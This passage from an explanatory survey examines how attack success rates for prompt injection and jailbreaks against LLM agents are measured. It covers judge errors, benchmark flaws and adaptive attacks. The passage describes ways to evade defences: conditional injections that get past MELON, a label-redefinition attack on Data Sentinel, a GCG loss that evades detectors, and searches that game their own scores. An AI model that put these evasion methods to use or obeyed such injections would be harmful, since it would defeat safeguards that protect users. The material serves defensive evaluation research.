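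Some attacks don't change the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues mention an injection in a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel. No mailbox or bank balance changes, so a check would have to examine the agent's answer.

A benchmark can use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge receives the prompt, the response and a written rubric, and it can recognise a refusal in any wording. But its labels depend on how the rubric is phrased, and the text it reads can mislead it.

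Researchers usually check the other judges against human judgements. But people are slow, and they also need a definition of undesirable behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom give a precise one. Without it, it isn't clear what a judge's "accuracy" measures.

### How judge errors change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds, as in the previous section. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

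A run that the judge labels a success is either a real success, which happens with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or a mislabelled failure, which happens with probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. The ASR that a study can expect to observe is therefore

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

This version assumes one attempt per scenario and the same error rates in every scenario.

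Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, A and B, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for both. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A's outputs, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B's.

$$\text{A: } 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46 \qquad \text{B: } 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

B looks considerably less safe than A. Readers cannot tell from the judge's overall accuracy that this difference is false, because the accuracy is 80% on both systems: $(0.76 + 0.84)/2$ for A and $(0.90 + 0.70)/2$ for B. A larger test set would only make the difference look more certain.

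If a study measures both error rates separately for each system, it can solve the equation for the true probability:

$$\alpha = \frac{E[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With the numbers above, this gives 0.5 for both systems. To measure the error rates, evaluators have to label a sample of each system's outputs by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each target model.

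False positives matter most when a defence is strong. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successful attacks but also labels 5% of the failed ones as successes. The expected measured success rate is then about 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. Even if the judge mislabels only 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, a hundred failed attempts will produce at least one false success in about 63% of scenarios.

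Some evidence suggests that judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. They also cite evidence that language-model judges favour their own outputs.

The attack can also affect the judge's error rate. Strings of unconnected characters may cause confused replies that commonly used judges classify as harmful. The judge in Huang and colleagues' Generation Exploitation study flagged replies made up entirely of special tokens as harmful, until the researchers filtered those replies out.

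### Changing only the judge

Erez and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research, measured how much the choice of judge matters while keeping the attacks and model outputs fixed. They used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends attack prompts to a model and reports a success rate for each attack category. Rules such as string matching make up 82% of its built-in judges.

The experimenters sent up to 100 prompts in each of 25 categories to three models and repeated this three times at temperature 0, collecting about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's default judge and the language model Grok-4.1, using a general rubric, each labelled every response. The experimenters called a category unstable if the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of its responses. Twenty-two categories were unstable, and in six of them the judges disagreed on more than half of the responses. Disagreement ranged from 1.3%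 in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

To help determine which judge was right in the unstable categories, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the same responses without access to the earlier labels. Garak's judges agreed with this verifier 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. But Garak's judges did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would not have been the best choice.

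In the Misleading category, Garak's judge agreed with the verifier on only 2% of responses. A merely unreliable judge would have agreed more often by chance, so the rule and the rubric probably measured different things.

These extremes and the overall figures overstate the gap for the two categories named after injection. On Prompt Inject, Garak's judge scored about 80% and Grok-4.1 scored 91%. On Latent Injection, they scored 89% and 91%.

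In this study, "accuracy" means agreement with another language model, the verifier. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, the verifier had recorded a success where the researcher saw a failure. Seven of those ten came from two categories in which the verifier tended to count a partly reproduced text as complete.

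The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. The range comes from the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagree. It is an upper limit, because the rate would shift by the full 33% only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

### Diverted agents and completed attacks

Partial success often complicates tests of agents. Suppose an injection tells an agent to email a security code to a stranger. The agent might start looking for the code and then stop, send the code without doing what the user asked, or send the code and also do what the user asked. Researchers have to decide which of these outcomes count as a successful attack.

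AgentDojo's main figure, the targeted attack success rate (ASR), is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal, whether or not it completes the user's task. AgentDojo sometimes also reports an untargeted ASR, the share of runs in which the agent fails the user's task or causes side effects that the attacker wanted. This includes failures unrelated to the attack. In the original tests, every model solved less than 66% of user tasks with no attack, so an injection with no effect would still have an untargeted ASR of roughly a third or more.

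In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, a submission scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For their automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the attacker's task. The main results apply this looser rule to the human attacks too, so that human and automated results can be compared. Getting the agent to complete both tasks is harder, but it is closer to what an attacker needs to keep the user from noticing.

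WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, tests web agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit and reports partial and complete success separately. According to Chen and colleagues' Meta-SecAlign study, the intermediate attack success rate (ASR) counts any run in which the agent turns to the injected task at some point, and the end-to-end ASR counts only runs in which the agent completes that task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists 21 attacker goals, two ordinary user tasks and two injection formats in WASP. These combine to make the 84 test cases that *Heads of Security* (2026) reports using.

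Later papers don't all use the same rate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts any diversion as a success for the attacker, as a precaution, and reports that its defence blocks every attack. This criterion is right for testing a defence, because an agent that never turns to the injected task can't complete it. In a paper that presents a new attack, the same criterion would overstate the attack's success. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", but that sentence doesn't name the criterion, so readers can't tell from it how often the attackers got what they wanted.

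### Low rates without resistance

An attack on an agent has to divert it and then rely on it to do the work:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{diverted}) \times P(\text{completes the task} \mid \text{diverted})$$

A weak agent might follow 60% of injections but complete the injected task in only 10% of those cases, giving an end-to-end ASR of 6%. A stronger agent that follows 20% of injections and completes the task in 90% of those cases has an ASR of 18%. Judged by ASR, the weak agent looks three times as safe, even though injections divert it three times as often. If the weak agent's owner switches to a more capable model that is equally easy to divert, the ASR could rise to 54%.

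In AgentDojo's travel environment, for example, one injection task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The recorded success rate of attacks on GPT-4o at this task is 0%, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often booked the hotel or sent the data without doing the other.

Reporting the intermediate rate next to the end-to-end rate helps reveal such cases. A useful control is to give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the task then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

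The agent may also never read the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) identifies this problem in WASP, where one user task is to comment on a GitLab issue to say that work is under way. The agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The paper replaces this task with one in which the right comment depends on whether the description mentions critical data loss. It also replaces a conspicuous default title, unrelated to the issue's content, with titles that fit.

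### When a search exploits its own score

The judge that counts successes at the end of a test is often too crude to guide an automated attack. Nasr and colleagues explain that a score that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish promising failed attempts from the rest, so the search becomes close to random guessing. They therefore used finer scores, but these could be exploited.

One reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ used the perplexity of the target string as its score. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token-forcing loss per token, so a low value means the target model is likely to produce the string. In one version of the experiment, the attacking model could choose both the target string and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the target model became likely to produce the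 string once more, which improved the score.

This did not show a weakness in StruQ, because the defence is meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in the data, and continuing a repetition doesn't require the model to obey anything. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a score should match real success as closely as possible and that researchers should read the attacks as well as the numbers. Their reported result against StruQ follows the defence's original test, in which the experimenters set the target phrase.

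Scores from trained classifiers have a similar weakness. Nasr and colleagues combined perplexity with the output of the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, when attacking two jailbreak defences. Such a classifier wrongly gives some texts high scores, and a search that tries many texts and keeps the highest-scoring ones tends to find them. The judge's FPR can therefore be much higher on optimised attacks than on ordinary responses, so correcting the ASR with the ordinary FPR would not remove the error.

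Using a different judge for the final count helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the Generation Exploitation study, the model that selected responses and the model that judged them had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably shared some errors. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a weakness in the scoring. AI agents that design attack algorithms can also exploit a benchmark's score.

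### Why a success rate needs utility beside it

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report a defended agent that came close to doing nothing. They added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks that require tools, and tested an injection detector with GPT-4o. The detector reduced the ASR from 56% to 0%, but it also reduced utility, measured without attacks, from 52% to 7%.

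Nasr and colleagues measured utility on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table shows some of their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the attack success rate (ASR) of the benchmark's fixed attack template.

| Defence | Utility | ASR, fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% |

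Protect AI's detector is a small classifier trained to recognise injected text. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38 of the 97 user tasks instead of 72, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell by half. Shutting down half of all runs at random would have had almost the same effect, leaving a utility of about 37% and an ASR of 15%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the detector did worse than random shutdowns would have, since utility fell from 57% to 29% and the ASR only from 35% to 31%. PIGuard, another detector, reduced Gemini's utility by the same amount but stopped every fixed attack. The comparison is rough because the ASR comes from a subset of 80 scenarios and the utility from all the user tasks.

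Nasr and colleagues also excluded some injection tasks when they calculated the Protect AI detector's ASR. In these tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to leak a secret, but the detector mistook the secret itself for an attack and removed it from the data, so no injection could succeed. Including these tasks would have credited the detector for deleting data that the user might need, but without them this row covers a slightly different set of scenarios from the others.

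Nasr and colleagues didn't test plan-first designs such as CaMeL, because the attack is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out, however, that these designs noticeably reduce utility. A fair test would need scenarios where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

### Faults in the benchmark tasks

Measuring utility under attack requires test cases that an agent can still complete when an injection is present. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of AgentDojo's test cases don't meet this requirement. In one, the injection replaces the contents of a bill that the user wants to pay, including the amounts. No defence can recover the missing text, so the agent can't pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the injection.

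Some of AgentDojo's utility checks were also too strict. One Slack task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the correct summary and a second message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections and rewrote checks of this kind, the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%. About 11 points of the utility loss previously attributed to attacks therefore came from the benchmark itself.

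Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more serious fault in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool belonging to the attacker. The benchmark added that tool to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen it. When they let GPT-4o choose freely from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A malicious tool forced into an agent's selection could be a real danger, but it is a different threat from text that persuades the agent to choose the tool.

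The utility score of Agent Security Bench was unreliable too. Its tools return the same response whatever the input, and the benchmark only checks whether the agent called the expected tools. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using either benchmark's figures and recommend their revised version of AgentDojo.

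They are also promoting a defence, a language model that rewrites tool outputs to remove injections. It reached an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo but 16% on Agent Security Bench, and they attribute the remaining successes to attacker tools that do nothing harmful, an explanation that favours their defence. However, the revised figures above come from GPT-4o without any defence, and they have released the corrected benchmarks for anyone to check.

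Badly chosen attack goals can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one was clearly against the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had treated the successful jailbreaks as violations of OpenAI's policy.

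The measured success rate also depends on how much the user's request specifies. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) divide requests into three kinds: those that name both the action and its details, those that name the action but leave the details to the data, and those that tell the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. Ma and colleagues argue that people typically leave such details to their agents. If so, a benchmark made up mainly of fully specified requests will understate how often attacks on the same agent would succeed in ordinary use.

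## Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the defence

PIGuard and MELON each have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in the table of Gemini 2.5 Pro results above. Both rates come from a single attack template, which AgentDojo's developers published in 2024, before either defence existed. When Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks that would work against each defence, using the same model and benchmark, the ASR rose to 71% for PIGuard and 89% for MELON.

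The template is a fixed attack, because nobody changed it to suit the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence under test. Researchers make different assumptions about what an adaptive attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses "adaptive" for black-box procedures that revise the injection based on how the defended agent behaves.

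### Why a low rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence

The argument for adaptive evaluation has three premises:

1. Someone who claims that a defence is robust claims that it holds against every attacker in the threat model, including the strongest.
2. Such an attacker may know how the defence works.
3. The people who wrote the fixed attacks did not know this, because the attacks are older than the defence.

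A fixed set of attacks therefore represents only some of the attackers that the claim covers, and it omits the ones most likely to succeed. Enlarging the set doesn't help. If a filter deletes any passage under a certain heading and is tested on 1,000 injections that all use that heading, the ASR is 0% with a narrow confidence interval. But anyone who has read about the filter can get past it by changing the heading.

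This problem affects only results that favour the defence. If a fixed attack succeeds, the defence has a weakness.

The second premise is an old security rule that defenders should assume the adversary knows the system's design. Nasr and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. The assumption is true for a defence with a published paper and open code, but an attacker has to learn how a proprietary defence works by probing it.

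A developer can avoid the argument by rejecting its first premise and claiming only that the detector stops the injections currently circulating online. A recent fixed set of attacks would be reasonable evidence for that claim. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. But developers design many defences using known attacks, so even this narrower claim needs a test on attacks that differ from the ones they used.

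The same thing had happened earlier with image classifiers. Leading conferences kept publishing defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, and other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Two of the standard references are Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper, which has "a false sense of security" in its title, and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. For image classifiers, projected gradient descent, an algorithm that needs little compute, was far better than any human at finding attacks. Language models have no equally reliable algorithm, so an attack on one may fail because the attack is weak. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider evaluation practice for language models worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because testers mostly reuse old prompts or run a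 generic algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

### How *The Attacker Moves Second* attacked 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a major security conference, in 2026. They attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO work through the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
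- StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors.
- MELON and Data Sentinel depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the data that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system assumes that an instruction in the data has taken over.

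RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection.

Every attack in the study follows the loop described earlier, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose, score, select and update.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a proprietary language model with no safety training. It receives the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. It sends a candidate attack to the defended system, receives the response and a score, reflects on both and writes a new candidate. Each session has five such rounds, and the best of the five scores counts. The experimenters ran 32 sessions for each test case and updated the attacker's weights with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares the sessions with one another. The score improved gradually against most defences, but early candidates failed immediately against Data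 Sentinel. About midway through training, the attacker found a few candidates that partly worked against Data Sentinel and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence.

The search attack sorts past candidates into cells by length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell, so that one successful style doesn't crowd out the rest. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a selection of past candidates, with their scores and the agent's responses, and writes eight new ones. The program inserts each new candidate into the scenario and runs the agent, and a second language model grades the outcome from 1 to 10. The search ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace environments, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

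### Success rates by defence

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every StruQ test case that Nasr and colleagues tried, mostly with text that imitated system-level instructions. Its success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. A gradient attack on RPO succeeded 96% of the time.

In the Data Sentinel test, the attacker has to make a model that should classify a text's sentiment classify it as spam or not spam instead, or the reverse. The measure is accuracy on the attacker's tasks, which was over 80%, about the same as against an undefended model. One successful text redefined the labels and presented sentiment as a clue for choosing between them. Because it never told the model to drop its original task, there was no obvious change of goal for the detector to pick up.

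For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the table gives the ASR of the search attack with four underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
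| PromptGuard | 94% | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 82% | 82% | 56% |
| MELON | 89% | 95% | 84% | 71% |

Meta-SecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so the top row shows the effect of that training. Its developers reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' runs, the fixed template succeeded in 35% of scenarios against the ordinary Llama and 5% against Meta-SecAlign, but the search attack succeeded in 100% and 96%.

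Fixed and adaptive results differ less for some other defences. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%. In their detailed results, the 1% is for Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack template. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely lowered the template's success rate, so even the fixed test showed that the defence did very little.

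GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the paper's headline attack success rate of over 90% for most defences. The fixed template never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so all eight rows would have looked perfectly safe in a fixed test. The search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

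The GPT-5 Mini column is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that prompting defences make a model no more robust, because Spotlighting lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios in each condition, the standard 95% interval for that difference is roughly 13 to 43 points, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain it. However, the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and each scenario had only one run. The same variation may explain why the rate is higher with Protect AI's detector than with no defence, although that row also leaves out some injection tasks.

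PIGuard resisted attacks best with three of the four models. It also caused one of the largest drops in utility, and Nasr and colleagues question whether it would do as well at a threshold with an acceptable number of false alarms.

### Knowledge, feedback and extra tries

Replacing a fixed template with a search changes several things at once. The attacker gets hundreds of tries instead of one, sees the result of each, and may know how the defence works. These differences don't matter if the only question is whether the defence holds. But to conclude that adaptation broke the defence, an evaluator needs to rule out that any attack would have worked with as many tries. GE's best of 392 has the same problem.

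In the MELON experiment, most of the attack's success didn't depend on knowing the defence. MELON's second run uses a neutral prompt that asks the model to summarise the tool outputs. The search attack reached an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about this, because some of its texts happened to take effect only in the real run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the paper and the implementation. It soon wrote conditional injections, designed to make the model take the harmful action unless its task was only to summarise. The second run then contained no matching tool call, and the ASR rose to 95%.

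The attacker's knowledge made a bigger difference in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections that either harm the user directly or steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence, and every adaptive attack had a success rate above 50%.

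The attacks add an optimised string of tokens to the injected instruction. To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues gave GCG two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term is the token-forcing loss for the agent's tool call. The second term falls as the detector becomes more likely to label the text harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A trained detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but it flagged 1% of the optimised ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

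Two of the eight defences target optimised strings in particular. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, as it does most GCG output, so the attackers switched to AutoDAN, an algorithm that produces readable text. Paraphrasing rewrites the data before the agent reads it, which scrambles a carefully chosen sequence of tokens. Against this, the attackers optimised one string to control the agent and a second to make the paraphraser reproduce the first. Zhan and colleagues compared these strings with ones that they had optimised against the same agent without the defence:

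| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimised attacks, so optimisation alone can't explain the gap. The strings optimised against a given defence were usually the most effective against it.

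Zhan and colleagues also point out that adaptive attacks achieved a higher ASR against defended agents than the 56% (Vicuna) and 9% (Llama) measured with no defence. The no-defence figures come from plain injections with no optimised string, so the comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agents more vulnerable. The models are small and old, and few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial agent. The optimisation targeted only the agent's first action and did little to help the second step of the data-stealing attacks.

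What feedback contributes is clearest in a benchmark of 21 scenarios by Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender starts each round afresh. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. Counting only the first round, the ASR was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and it was still rising when the experiment stopped. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

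Those totals don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. All attackers had 15 attempts, but only some could see the history of their earlier ones. The attackers with the history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

The gap between one round and 15 may be larger here than in other benchmarks. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favours scenarios where the first try fails. The defenders in this experiment also had no tools and only produced text, which was checked for forbidden content or a wrong decision.

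The agent-hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025 show that an attack adapted to a model can work on new tasks without further tries. The tests used a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the old one. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, write new attacks for this version using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment. On a held-out set of user tasks, the strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11% and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

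They carry over less well to other models. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the original model and 12% against the others. Every adaptive attack becomes a fixed one once somebody saves it in a dataset, so a new model's low ASR on saved attacks may show only that it differs from the model they were written for.

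### How much the attacker may spend and see

Nasr and colleagues put no artificial limit on the attacker's computation because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. A critic could call this unrealistic, since almost anything might fail against unlimited resources. Some security mechanisms do rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, but breaking good encryption takes more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer that kind of security.

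This reply is right about the word "robust". But an organisation choosing a defence still has reason to care how many resources an attack takes, since a detector that makes each attack take ten times as many might drive some attackers elsewhere. The search attack didn't need enormous resources. In scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

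The attacker's feedback is a more serious departure from ordinary conditions. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, their search received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every query. Someone who plants an injection in a stranger's mailbox may get no feedback. That attacker can first develop the attack on a private copy of the same assistant, and the CAISI results suggest that attacks developed this way work on new tasks. Jain and colleagues' 12% suggests that an attack developed on a different model is much less likely to succeed. An evaluation with full feedback therefore describes attackers who can obtain the product they are attacking, which is easy for a commercial assistant and harder for a company's internal one.

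### Why the rates do not rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences, and the warning matters most where the attacks and tests differ. The 100% for StruQ comes from reinforcement learning and a test in which the model only has to print a phrase. The 71% for PIGuard comes from search and a test in which the agent has to call tools. Picking the best attack for each defence is the right way to test whether that defence can fail, but it doesn't give a fair comparison of how often two defences fail.

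The rows of the AgentDojo table are closer to a fair comparison, because they share the same search method and budget. They also share the same scenarios, except that Protect AI's row is missing some tasks.

Ranking defences properly requires a standard procedure that adapts the attack to each defence separately. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) follows this approach, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each target model and comparing undefended and defended versions of that model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* tests seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B against a set of fixed attacks and a set of adaptive attacks, and reports the highest attack success rate in each set. It concludes that a defence chosen for its results against fixed attacks can fail once the attacker optimises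 against it.

### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues tested defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring an injection. They did not test plan-first designs such as CaMeL, so their results don't show that every known defence fails.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that defences outside the model are in much the same position as the 12 were before 2025, because most of their good results come from fixed attacks. There are exceptions. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, indirect routes by which information can leak despite the rules. The developers of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, tested their own defence with adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

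Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them after reading a tool's output. The adaptive attack targeted that language model by disguising the harmful action as an already-authorised routine step. Averaged over three environments and three runs, the ASR was 25.8% without the defence, 4.2% with Progent against the fixed template, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive attack.

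An attacker who knows the defence can also use the fixed template, so an adaptive attack that does worse than the template is a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. In one of the three environments, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Progent also lowered utility under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this type, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They think the outcome fits the idea that rules in code are harder to beat than a detector, but does not prove it.

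*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, using an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. The attacker was tested on nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking, and every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before delivery, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This task suits such a filter unusually well because code can search a reply for a known secret. An unauthorised payment could be harder to catch this way, since it may look exactly like an authorised one.

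### When an adaptive attack fails

A successful attack shows that a defence is broken, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a failed attack does not show that the defence works. In their view, the value of an evaluation depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence. Critics could object that no defence can ever pass such a test. Defenders can still gather evidence by testing against stronger attackers, but they have to describe the attacker when they report each result.

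*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an attack in which 16 copies of a language model work in eight teams of two. The agents test candidate injections, share notes and look at the best candidates so far. Together they can make at most 320 queries per scenario. An injection succeeds only if it makes the target model call a particular tool, with nearly exact arguments, in its next turn.

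The attacker's goal in each of their 100 synthetic scenarios is a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Most benchmarks use malicious goals, so a model can score well by recognising danger even if it follows other injected instructions. Harmless goals separate the ability to ignore injected instructions from the ability to recognise danger, but they also make the rates hard to compare with AgentDojo's, because the model has less reason to refuse.

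When Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. By the arithmetic given earlier, zero successes in 100 puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 3%. That bound was correct for these weaker attackers but far too low for Gemini 4 Argon itself, which as the attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of queries and in 34 with the full budget.

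Gemini 4 Argon was still by far the most resistant model. With the full budget, the same attacker succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so these rates apply to the models alone and not to Google's products.

An attacker can also learn from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of attack strategies. When the list stayed empty, the ASR was 65% within 150 queries. When the attacker could add each successful strategy to the list during the test, the ASR was 95%. As the list grows, the attacker is better informed in later scenarios than in early ones, so the results are not independent and the usual confidence intervals don't strictly apply.

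Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run the same attack on a newer system. The one open implementation they could use, Prompt Siren, succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external defences on. A version of their own attack, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6. These counts are too small to establish which attack is stronger, but a developer with only Prompt Siren would have measured an ASR of 2.5% rather than 7.5%.

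## Number of attempts and cost per success

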